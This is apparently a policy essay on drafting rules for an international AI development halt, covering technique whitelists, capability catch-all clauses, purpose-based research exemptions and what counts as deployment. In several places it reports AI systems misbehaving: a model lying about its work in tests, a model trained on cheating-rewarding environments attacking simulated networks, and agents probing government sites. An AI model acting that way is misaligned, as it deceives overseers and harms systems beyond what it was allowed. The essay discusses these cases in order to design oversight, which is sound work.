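A permitted list is the strongest form of catch-all because an activity is forbidden until somebody approves it. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body keeps an "AI Technique Whitelist", and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only the techniques on it. Inspectors check the training code before they approve a run. Developers may make small changes during a run, but only ones the technical body has approved in advance.

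The whitelist restricts the use of more efficient training methods, which a compute limit cannot do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a lab discovered an equally large improvement, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows, would match a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the old method. The whitelist would keep the lab from using the discovery in any run above 10^22 FLOP. It would also help detect forbidden research, because an unfamiliar method in the training code would suggest that some had taken place.

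The list has no effect below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody needs approval. A run just under that line with the new method would match a run of about 7 × 10^22 FLOP with the old one, so the draft relies on a research ban to stop such discoveries. The ban covers research that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose systems, as well as some work on AI chips. The treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a broader ban that also covers improvements in the efficiency of "deployment, or use". In both cases the technical body decides whether to ban restricted research or only monitor it, and may revise the categories.

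The technical body's director may change some limits for thirty days when waiting would be a security risk. This emergency power covers only the compute thresholds, the size of a registered chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research, so the body could not use it to remove a technique from the whitelist if that technique turned out to be dangerous. The body could still order a pause to a run or a whole class of runs, and the American or Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve new ones. The omission would therefore matter mainly if a government disputed how far a pause order could go.

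The draft's emergency clause also does not explicitly limit changes to those that make the rules stricter. The condition about security risks implies this limit, but a director could argue that a temporary increase in the compute threshold was necessary to train a defensive system. One added sentence could set the limit for the joint lab.

### Safety research and the keeper of the list

Suppose a safety team invents a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users. A useful test takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but the method is new, so it isn't on the list. Under MIRI's draft, the team could first try it on a smaller model. But a method that works on a small model may fail on the large models that people worry about.

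The draft allows exceptions for "safety evaluations" and other activities that the director considers safe. These exceptions can permit larger runs or make approval the default, but the draft does not say that they suspend the whitelist. The safety team might therefore get approval for the size of its run and still have to wait for approval of its method. A joint lab should cover both in one decision.

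Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that better algorithms would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and that monitoring those computers would be worse than restricting research. This is a reasonable argument for a halt that may last decades. In a six-month halt, algorithms have much less time to improve, and a two-month wait for approval could use up a third of the time available for a safety project.

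Whoever keeps the list also gains a lot of power. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, appoints and can recall the technical body's director, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions. China could therefore block a technique that only American companies knew how to use, and the United States could do the same to China. Neither would have to lie about its reasons, since every new technique carries some risk, and officials who refuse one will rarely be blamed for the research they prevented.

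The permitted list should describe techniques precisely enough for an inspector to recognise them in code, but let engineers change ordinary settings within stated ranges. An entry that listed only "reinforcement learning" would allow almost any new algorithm of that type, while one that specified every setting would force engineers to apply for permission several times a day.

In the joint lab, an independent technical panel could keep the permitted list, give written reasons for refusals and decide on safety projects within ten working days. If it missed the deadline, the application could go to a second panel with a shorter deadline, because approving a large run by default would be too risky. The first panel should be able to suspend a technique immediately, but the members would have to confirm its permanent removal.

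### A clause on any process that increases capability

A permitted list of training techniques does not restrict methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. MIRI's draft excludes these methods, "such as prompting", from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. A drafter might try to cover them by extending the halt to "any other process that materially increases capability".

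These words would cover even prompting, which means writing instructions for a model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The clause would have made it illegal to type that sentence during a halt.

Tools can have a similar effect. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo an interface for searching, editing and running code. It solved 12.5% of a set of real software problems, compared with 1.3% when it received only some relevant files and had to answer directly. Allowing a model more computation per answer would also count, although in many products the user chooses the amount.

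Whether the clause covers these three cases depends on what "capability" means. If it means the best the model could do with ideal instructions, tools and time, none of these changes increases it, because the model already had the ability. The clause would then cover nothing it was meant to add. If it means what the system does in practice, the clause covers all three cases, but it also applies whenever a customer writes a better question.

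The second reading would also interfere with safety testing. An evaluator checking whether a model could help somebody build a weapon has to try many prompts and tools, because a criminal would. If a halt banned this, the members would know less about the model's dangers.

More specific rules work better for these known cases.

| Change | Effect of the broad clause | More workable rule |
|---|---|---|
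| Prompting | Forbids ordinary use | Leave handwritten prompts free, and limit the computation for automated searches |
| Tool access | Treats a calculator like a robotic laboratory | Permit the tools already in use at the vote, with approval for others |
| Larger inference budgets | Makes legality depend on the question | Cap computation per task at twice the highest level in use before the vote |

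The catch-all can then deal with methods that nobody foresaw. The reporting duty in Article 4 is a good model, because it requires an exporter to report what it knows and leaves the decision to the authority:

During a halt, the lab must report any process not covered by another rule if it knows, or has good reason to believe, that the process raises a system's score on the sealed tests by more than five points. The lab must suspend the process for up to 14 days while the technical panel decides whether the halt covers it. The panel may also declare a process covered on its own initiative. That declaration lasts 30 days unless the members extend it.

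Suppose the lab lets fifty copies of its model check one another's work in a way that no rule mentions, and the score on the sealed tests rises from 30% to 44%. The lab must then report and suspend the process, but it has done nothing wrong up to that point. If the panel decides that the halt covers the process, the lab must stop using it.

The lab could avoid learning about such gains by not running the tests. The agreement should therefore have outsiders test the lab's systems every month, and presume that the lab knew of a gain if it refused them access. The testers should be free to use any prompts, tools and inference budgets, provided they do not give the lab any method that works better than its own.

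## Purpose-based definitions and research exemptions

A customer's better prompt and a lab's unauthorized research can raise an AI system's score by the same amount. Drafters often distinguish such acts by purpose. For example, a locksmith and a burglar may carry the same lock picks, but the English Theft Act 1968 punishes only someone who has them away from home for use in a burglary or theft.

Under a halt, a lab could use the same training code to prepare a model for release or to study why the model gives its overseers deceptive answers. A purpose-based definition could forbid the release work and allow the research. Such a definition is weak because the lab knows more about its purposes than anyone else and is the first to describe them.

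### Declared, inferred and deemed purpose

Suppose the police stop a burglar at night and she says she is a locksmith. If the law relies on declared purpose, they have to let her go. If it relies on purpose inferred from conduct, they can consider that she has no customers nearby and is carrying the floor plan of a jewelry shop. A law can also deem a purpose, which means assigning it to everyone who meets a description, whatever they wanted. For example, it could treat anyone with lock picks near a closed shop after midnight as a burglar.

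Declarations of purpose are easy to collect and easy to fake, but they become more useful if the law holds people to them. A lab that trains a model "for research only" could lose the right to release it later. Purpose inferred from evidence is harder to fake, but inferring it takes time and good records. Deeming certain facts to establish purpose is quick and predictable, but it can also cover innocent conduct. A rule that treats carrying lock picks as proof of intent to burgle, for example, would apply to a locksmith on an emergency call. Product law similarly uses both makers' claims and outside evidence to classify goods by intended use.

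### "Types and quantities" in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. To ban the weapon without closing the factories, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are weapons unless somebody intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

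The second condition gives inspectors something to check. If a government holds fifty tonnes of the nerve agent sarin and says it is for testing gas masks, the quantity doesn't fit the stated purpose, because such tests need very little. If it says the sarin is for farming, the type of chemical doesn't fit. Inspectors can spot either mismatch without having to find out what the government intends. The definition also works as a catch-all clause, because it covers chemicals that nobody had invented in 1997.

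For the most dangerous chemicals, the Convention adds a fixed limit on quantity. A state may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never have more than one tonne of them in total. Even a genuine research project would be illegal if it needed two tonnes.

The check on types and quantities works best when the permitted and forbidden purposes require very different amounts. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent for a battlefield, while a laboratory needs grams. A few kilograms is harder to judge, because a defense laboratory might need that much and a terrorist could do great damage with it. Training runs are often hard to judge for the same reason, since a study of how a frontier model behaves may require a frontier model.

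### Whaling in the Antarctic

The 1946 whaling convention exempts research without any condition on types and quantities. Article VIII lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on number it "thinks fit". The exemption mattered little until the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan started a research program in the Antarctic in 1987, killed about 6,700 minke whales there over 18 years, and sold the meat.

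In 2005 Japan replaced it with a larger program, JARPA II, whose yearly targets were about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010, and the International Court of Justice decided the case, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, in March 2014.

Japan argued that the government issuing a permit should judge what science requires. The Court accepted that the government decides whether to issue a permit, but held that the purpose of the killing could not depend simply on that government's perception. It declined to define scientific research in general terms and found that JARPA II could broadly be described as research. But it distinguished between doing research and killing whales "for purposes of" research. To decide whether the killing was for those purposes, it examined whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

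Officials' motives therefore didn't matter. The judges noted that governments often pursue several goals with one policy, and that selling the meat did not by itself make the permits illegal. But Japan could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

On that test, the program had several faults:

- **Alternatives.** The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could replace more of the killing with methods such as taking skin samples from living whales.
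- **Sample size.** Japan had roughly doubled the minke target although the objectives had changed little, and had not waited for the Commission's scientists to finish reviewing the first program.
- **Actual catch.** The ships caught 853 minke whales in the first season, but only 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. They caught 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks at all.
- **Output.** After about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could name two peer-reviewed papers. They used data from nine whales and did not concern the program's objectives.

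Japan's shortfall in catches was especially damaging to its case. One objective was to model competition between whale species, which was the main reason for catching three of them. Yet Japan left its plan unchanged when it was catching almost only minkes. It blamed protesters for the low catches, but also said it could still get useful results by continuing for longer. The Court took that second claim as a sign that the original target had been larger than necessary.

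The judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Hisashi Owada, dissenting, thought the treaty left the decision mainly to the government concerned, whose good faith the Court should presume.

Japan obeyed the order and caught no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015 it began a new research program with a target of 333 minke whales a year, although a panel of experts convened by the Commission had found that the proposal did not show a need to kill any. The new target was about 60% below the old one, but higher than the catch in either of JARPA II's last two seasons. Japan also excluded disputes about research on marine life from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

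The Court showed that outsiders can judge a program's purpose from its research plan, catch records and publications, without evidence of anyone's private intentions. But the ruling came more than eight years after JARPA II's first catch. And because the test takes the stated objectives as given, Japan could design its next program to avoid the same criticism.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

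The United States tried to avoid judging researchers' motives when it paused funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger properties. Virologists usually do this work to prepare for epidemics, so an exemption for good purposes would have covered nearly all of it. In October 2014 the White House suspended new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

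This test depends on what an informed scientist would expect before the experiment. The pause can therefore apply even to a researcher who only wants a vaccine. A researcher whose virus becomes more dangerous has not broken the rule if such a scientist would not have expected that result.

When the pause ended in December 2017, Donald McNeil reported in *The New York Times* that it had stopped 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had later exempted ten of them. Five concerned influenza and five MERS. Some of the MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments, because ordinary mice don't catch MERS. Mice are mammals, so the wording covered this work even though few people would have called it dangerous. If officials exempt almost half of the projects a rule stops, the rule's description is probably too broad, though the figures could also mean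 that officials were generous with exemptions.

The best-known dispute about the pause's scope involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Their scientists planned to combine a bat coronavirus called WIV1 with surface proteins from other bat viruses. In 2016 an NIH institute suggested the pause might apply. EcoHealth replied that nobody had shown WIV1 to cause disease in people, and that the proteins came from viruses even less similar to SARS than WIV1 was. The institute agreed the project was outside the pause, but told the scientists to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Some altered viruses later grew much better than that in the lungs of mice carrying a human gene. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, while EcoHealth said it had included the data in its 2018 progress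 report.

Scientists can also disagree about whether a virus has gained anything. In a 2015 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Vineet Menachery and colleagues described putting a bat virus's surface protein on a SARS virus adapted to mice. The resulting virus was less harmful to mice than the adapted virus, but more harmful than the same virus with an ordinary SARS protein. Whether the experiment increased the danger depends on which virus is the baseline, and a halt on gains in AI capability likewise needs a fixed baseline.

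The government kept the words "reasonably anticipated" after the pause. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the health department for not explaining them. A policy published in 2024 defines an outcome as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even without much confidence. The definition excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely.

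That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, a deadline they missed. In the meantime, the order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covers work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. *Nature* reported in July 2025 that the NIH was suspending dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

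The phrase "seek or achieve" covers both purpose and effect. It applies to a scientist who tries to make a germ more dangerous and fails, and to one who does so by accident. In an AI halt, the same words would cover a failed attempt to build a stronger model and a safety experiment that unexpectedly produced one. Researchers who produce a stronger model by accident need lenient treatment, because otherwise they would have a reason not to look for unexpected results.

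### How OpenAI and Anthropic worded their halts

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their own work in 2026, and nothing in their accounts suggests that either relabelled work to continue it. Their statements are still useful to drafters because they show what engineers and managers wrote when they had to decide what should stop.

| Halt | What the company paused | What the wording left out | Restart |
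|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment" | Models not intended for deployment, and other kinds of training | After two weeks, but later for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models | Less capable models | 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | "Higher-risk" training environments on unreleased models | Environments with lower risk | After several weeks for most, but later for some |

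OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) refers to models "intended for deployment", which defines them by their declared purpose. Taken literally, this wording would not cover a model that the company was training only as an experiment, even if managers later decided to release it. It would also exclude a reward model that the company never meant to release but that could later improve a product.

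Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause. The largest planned run stayed on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the same pause as covering "certain frontier training", including some for Astra, then its next flagship model. It added that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. "Certain" is accurate, but outsiders could not use it to determine whether the pause covered a particular run.

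In the same August post, OpenAI described stricter, more technical rules. Right after the July incident, it had stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. An engineer can check this from a run's settings without knowing the run's purpose. New monitoring rules applied to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Naming a reference model gives a drafter a more stable threshold than "most capable", since a model can leave that class when the lab builds a better one.

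The September wording, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), poses a different difficulty because "with tool-use" might apply only to inference (running a finished model) or to training and evaluation as well. On the first reading, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. On the second, it could continue any training that used no tools, which would include ordinary pre-training. IANS summarised the pause in the first way. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, which does not settle whether pre-training had stopped. The reference to internal inference suggests that customers could use the models throughout.

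By describing tool use as "defined broadly," the company signaled that it did not intend to look for gaps in its own rule. That signal is helpful to employees during a voluntary pause, but the parties to a binding halt would need the definition itself, because a member who wanted to continue would define tool use narrowly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sorts work by risk instead of intended use. A training environment is a simulated task together with a program that scores the model's attempts, and Anthropic paused the higher-risk ones for unreleased models. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for manual review and others for a better automatic monitor. Cyber evaluations had also stopped and resumed. Classifying work by risk tracks the danger more closely than classifying it by purpose, but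 someone has to judge the risk, and Anthropic acknowledged that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed environments that its automatic monitors had flagged.

In April, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month. That wording is easier to check because an inspector could compare files instead of judging anyone's purpose or how risky a task is. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. But a freeze on changes does not by itself stop anyone from training in existing environments.

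*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the website LessWrong, concludes that both companies stopped only the parts of their work they could not trust until they had taken precautions. That is a reasonable aim for a safety pause, but a halt meant to hold back capabilities would need to cover much more.

Outsiders could check very little of this. New products were poor evidence, because a company may finish training a model weeks before releasing it. The essay on LessWrong makes this point about Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released while some of its environments were still paused. Outsiders also could not tell when the September pause ought to end. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to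 judge its own confidence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. If that was its first announcement, the public did not know for three weeks that the pause had ended.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that companies should take enough time to reach reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. Her argument supports ending a halt once safeguards are in place, but someone other than the company should confirm that they are. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review and found new weaknesses. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two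 groups had not verified the fixes.

Outside assessors' access improved after the pauses. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. To verify a halt, the assessors would need to see at least the list of running jobs.

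### When the law assumes the purpose

MIRI's draft agreement presumes that AI development is aimed at creating artificial superintelligence whenever it lacks explicit authorization and exceeds the agreement's limits. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Without this presumption, a government would struggle to prove that a company was trying to build such a system, since the company could say that it wanted a better office assistant.

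The draft agreement assumes that a company that secretly trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP is pursuing superintelligence. This saves a lot of argument, but the assumption will often be false. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously, because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that secretly trained a similar model to translate novels would use about four times the limit. As drafted, the assumption gives the company no chance to prove that it wasn't pursuing superintelligence.

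Canada's Supreme Court considered a milder rule in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Under the drug law of the time, a person found to possess a narcotic had to prove that he did not mean to sell it. David Oakes had eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. The Court struck the rule down because possessing a small amount is weak evidence of intent to sell. A presumption that applied only to large amounts would have been easier to defend, because few people have an innocent explanation for possessing that much.

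The amount of training in MIRI's draft is large by most companies' standards, and secrecy adds to the suspicion. Still, the consequences could be severe, since Scher and colleagues want the coalition to disrupt superintelligence projects if necessary. A joint lab's agreement could make a more modest assumption, treating any unreported training above the allowance of 10^23 FLOP as work to increase capability. This assumption would be enough to justify stopping the run and putting the results in custody, but not punishing anyone.

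An assumption of this kind also does nothing about work below the limits, such as the eleven successive post-training runs.

### Testing a safety-research exemption

The joint lab's members will want some safety research to continue during a halt, including research that needs training. The lab can already run an experiment if it commits itself to deleting the model. But researchers sometimes need to keep a model for months so that colleagues can study it, and a correction allowance of 10^23 FLOP is small. A simple exemption for "training for safety research" would repeat the weakness of the whaling permits. A version with objective checks could read:

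> During a halt, the lab may train models to answer a safety question that the technical panel has approved, as long as the model type, data type and amount of computation are consistent with answering that question. This training may use no more than 10^24 FLOP in total per halt. Nobody may deploy the resulting models, during the halt or afterwards, or use them or their outputs to build other models.

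Suppose a team has a new training method meant to make the lab's model more honest. With the old method, the model lies about its work in 20% of tests, and the team hopes to reduce this to 10%. The rate varies between runs, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The team asks for 40 runs of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, a total of 8 × 10^23, and wants to keep all the models until the halt ends.

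The request is under the cap of 10^24 FLOP, but the amount doesn't match the question. With six runs of each method, the team would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those twelve runs need 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the request. The panel should approve twelve runs or ask the team to show why it needs more. The team might have a good reason, such as wanting to detect much smaller differences too.

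The type of training matters as well. If nine-tenths of the practice tasks are difficult programming problems with no opportunity to lie, the model will learn a lot of programming and little about honesty, so the panel should ask for different tasks. It should also ask whether the team could answer its question with a smaller model or by studying models the lab already has, just as a whale researcher might take a skin sample instead of killing the whale.

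So far the panel has judged only the plan, but JARPA II shows why it also has to monitor the work. Suppose that after two months the team has completed eight runs with the new method and none with the old one. The lab has eight new models but can't compare the methods, just as Japan could not study competition among three whale species by catching minkes. The panel should approve the first four runs, two of each method, and release the computation for the rest only after it has seen the results. It can't wait for a journal to publish them, because the halt lasts only six months.

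Such a check would need the evidence described in *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, by Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Apollo proposes that third parties examine saved copies of the model from different stages of training, its attempts at the tasks, the environments, the reward signals, the datasets, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The proposal is meant to detect models that secretly pursue their own goals, but the same records would show whether an honesty experiment was mostly teaching a model to program.

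The tenfold limit in the Wuhan project suggests another safeguard. If any model from the experiment scores more than five points above the lab's best system on the sealed capability tests, work should stop until the panel has reviewed that model. Outsiders should run the tests, because NIH and EcoHealth later disagreed about whether the scientists had reported their own results on time.

Some genuine research will pass these checks even though it uses large models and produces models that behave badly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 environments that reward cheating, to test whether this would make it more likely to do harm. The trained model attacked other systems in simulated computer networks. Anthropic ran the same simulations on the model from before that training and on several public models, and none behaved as badly. The environments suited the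 question, the comparison made the result informative, and Anthropic published its findings. A panel would still need to check how much computation the research used and who could use the model afterwards.

The hardest problem is a research question broad enough to justify almost any experiment. If the lab asks how models more capable than today's will behave, the obvious experiment is to build one, and every part of the design may be reasonable for that aim. The International Court of Justice would have had little basis for rejecting such a plan, because it took Japan's objectives as given. The panel therefore needs the power to reject the question as well as the method. The fixed cap limits the damage if the panel makes a mistake, as the one-tonne limit does for nerve agents. A cap of 10^24 FLOP will also stop some valuable research on large models. The members could raise the cap, but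 only by the two-thirds vote they need for a deployment. Otherwise, a simple majority that can call a halt could also exempt its own projects from that halt.

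## When a test, preview or internal release counts as deployment

A lab could get around a deployment vote, or a ban on deploying research models, by calling a release something else. AI companies already have several names for releases short of a full launch. A research preview or experimental version is often open to the public, with a warning that the model is unfinished. A trusted-tester program gives access to chosen outsiders. A staged rollout starts with a small group and keeps adding people. Internal use is limited to the company, but thousands of employees or automated copies of the model may be doing real work.

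The names "test", "preview" and "internal release" are often accurate, and gradual release is a sensible way to find faults. But a developer can also give any of these names to a product that people already depend on.

### Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an experimental version. Paying subscribers got it first, and within a week anyone could use it for free, with some limits. Google did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's tests, limitations and risks. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models it released.

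In early April, TechCrunch asked Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, about the missing model card. She said the release was experimental, Google wanted feedback, and a card would follow when the model became generally available. She also said Google had already tested the model for safety. That same week, Google began charging developers for access to a "preview" of the model.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation "meager". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

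The two sides agreed on nearly all the facts. The card came out three weeks after the public could first use the model and two months before general availability in June, so whether it was late depended on which of those dates counted as the "release".

Other companies released models without model cards and did not justify this by calling the models "experimental". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its version of a model card, because it did not consider the model a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a card until August. Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro at its launch that November, although it still called the developers' version a preview.

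### Placing on the market and putting into service

The EU's AI Act has two triggers, which Pistillo (2025) examines in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. A company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system in the EU for first use by someone else or for the company's own use.

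The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through a web chatbot or a mobile app, and copying it onto a customer's own computers. A public research preview therefore counts from its first day, whatever the company calls it, and so does the first stage of a staged rollout.

A trusted-tester program is more likely to fall outside the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text of Article 2 as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX. Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk systems in such conditions, generally for up to six months with one extension. The people involved must normally consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

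Internal use is the most disputed case. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment more generally, but thinks it arguably does unless the company developed and uses the system solely for scientific research. One objection is that the Act mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. He replies that companies usually build such a model into a larger system before using it. Under one of the Act's recitals, a company that puts its own system into service also places the model inside it on the market.

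A joint lab should use the term "putting into service" rather than "market" in its rules, because it covers own use and does not require a sale. If the rules said "market" and the lab gave a model to a member's tax office, the lab's lawyers could argue that two public bodies had merely cooperated, without any commercial activity.

### California and New York

Under the definitions in California's SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The law exempts access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same definition and exemption.

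Under both laws, it makes no difference whether a release is free or experimental, but "primary purpose" leaves room for argument. Google could have said in 2025 that it mainly wanted feedback, even while charging some users. California's vetoed *SB 1047* was stricter. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill would have barred the developer from using it for any purpose "not exclusively related" to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Under that wording, a test that also served customers would not have been exempt.

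Neither California nor New York counts internal use as deployment, but both regulate it separately. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model extensively within the company. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York imposes similar duties, but its definitions do not specify how much use is "extensive".

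The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally went further, defining "deploy" to include using a frontier model for any purpose other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. An employee who used the model to write the company's payroll software would have deployed it. The amendment removed this part of the definition.

| What the lab calls it | EU AI Act | California and amended New York law | Original New York law |
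|---|---|---|---|
| Research preview or experimental version, open to the public | Counts | Counts, unless the primary purpose is development or evaluation | Counts, unless it is for development or evaluation |
| Trusted-tester program | May be exempt before release, but not in real-world conditions | Exempt if the primary purpose is development or evaluation | Exempt if it is for development or evaluation |
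| Staged rollout | First stage counts | First stage counts, with the same exception | First stage counts, with the same exception |
| Internal use at scale | Counts in some cases; the rest is disputed | Not deployment, but extensive use brings other duties | Counts, apart from training, evaluation and legal compliance |

The term "third party" would be ambiguous for a joint lab, because the member states own it. A ministry that used the model could claim to be part of the lab, so the agreement should treat every member government as a third party.

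### "Research use only" in drug and device law

Sellers were mislabeling medical products long before AI companies began releasing previews. Under US regulations, a drug's or device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people responsible for its labeling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from the product's design, its advertising and the circumstances of its sale. A seller who intends a powder for patients therefore cannot change its legal status by labeling it for another use.

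The FDA lets makers sell laboratory test components that are still in the research phase without the usual clearance if they label them "For Research Use Only". But in guidance published in November 2013, the FDA warned that the label alone is not enough. It also considers whether the maker advertises the product for diagnosing patients or helps a clinical laboratory validate it for that purpose.

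In December 2024, the FDA sent warning letters to Summit Research Peptides and several other online sellers of weight-loss drugs. Summit sold products such as semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, as research materials not for human consumption. The FDA concluded from claims on Summit's website that the company was selling drugs for people. A warning letter is only the agency's view, but courts have used the same reasoning. In *United States v. Travia* (2001), the defendants had sold balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert and argued that they had made no claims about its use. A federal judge in Washington rejected this argument because buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for.

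Under a 2021 amendment, the FDA does not infer a new intended use merely because a company knows that doctors use its approved product for something else. In its 2011 draft of the laboratory guidance, the FDA wanted makers to stop supplying customers they knew were using research products for diagnosis, but it dropped this from the final version. An AI lab deserves less leniency because a manufacturer loses control of a product when it ships it, while a lab that runs a model on its own computers can see how people use it and cut them off.

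Medical device law also regulates the test itself. A company studying an unapproved device may not promote it commercially, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, or unduly prolong the study. These rules would suit AI previews, some of which last many months and earn money throughout.

### A functional test for deployment

The FDA weighs all the evidence together, which is fair but hard to predict. A joint lab needs an answer before it gives anybody access. Its agreement could instead treat a release as a test only if it stays within limits on five observable facts:

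| Fact | Limit for a test |
|---|---|
| Users | At most 1,000 people in any 12 months, not counting the teams that build and evaluate the model |
| Reliance | Nobody acts on an output unless a person has done or fully checked the task |
| Payment | The lab recovers no more than its costs |
| Reversibility | The lab can end all access within an hour, and nobody else holds the weights |
| Outside systems | The model can act only on systems set up for the test |

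A release that exceeds any one limit is a deployment. If it had to exceed several, a lab could offer a free model to millions of people, or sell an expensive one to fifty banks, without either counting as a deployment. No test may last longer than six months without a vote, so a lab cannot keep a preview running indefinitely.

"Users" has to include everyone who receives the model's outputs. Otherwise, one trusted tester could build a chatbot on the model and serve a million customers from a single account. The kind of user also matters, because a thousand security researchers trying to break the model are clearly testing it, while a thousand judges using it to draft rulings probably are not. The limit on reliance separates the two groups without anyone guessing their motives.

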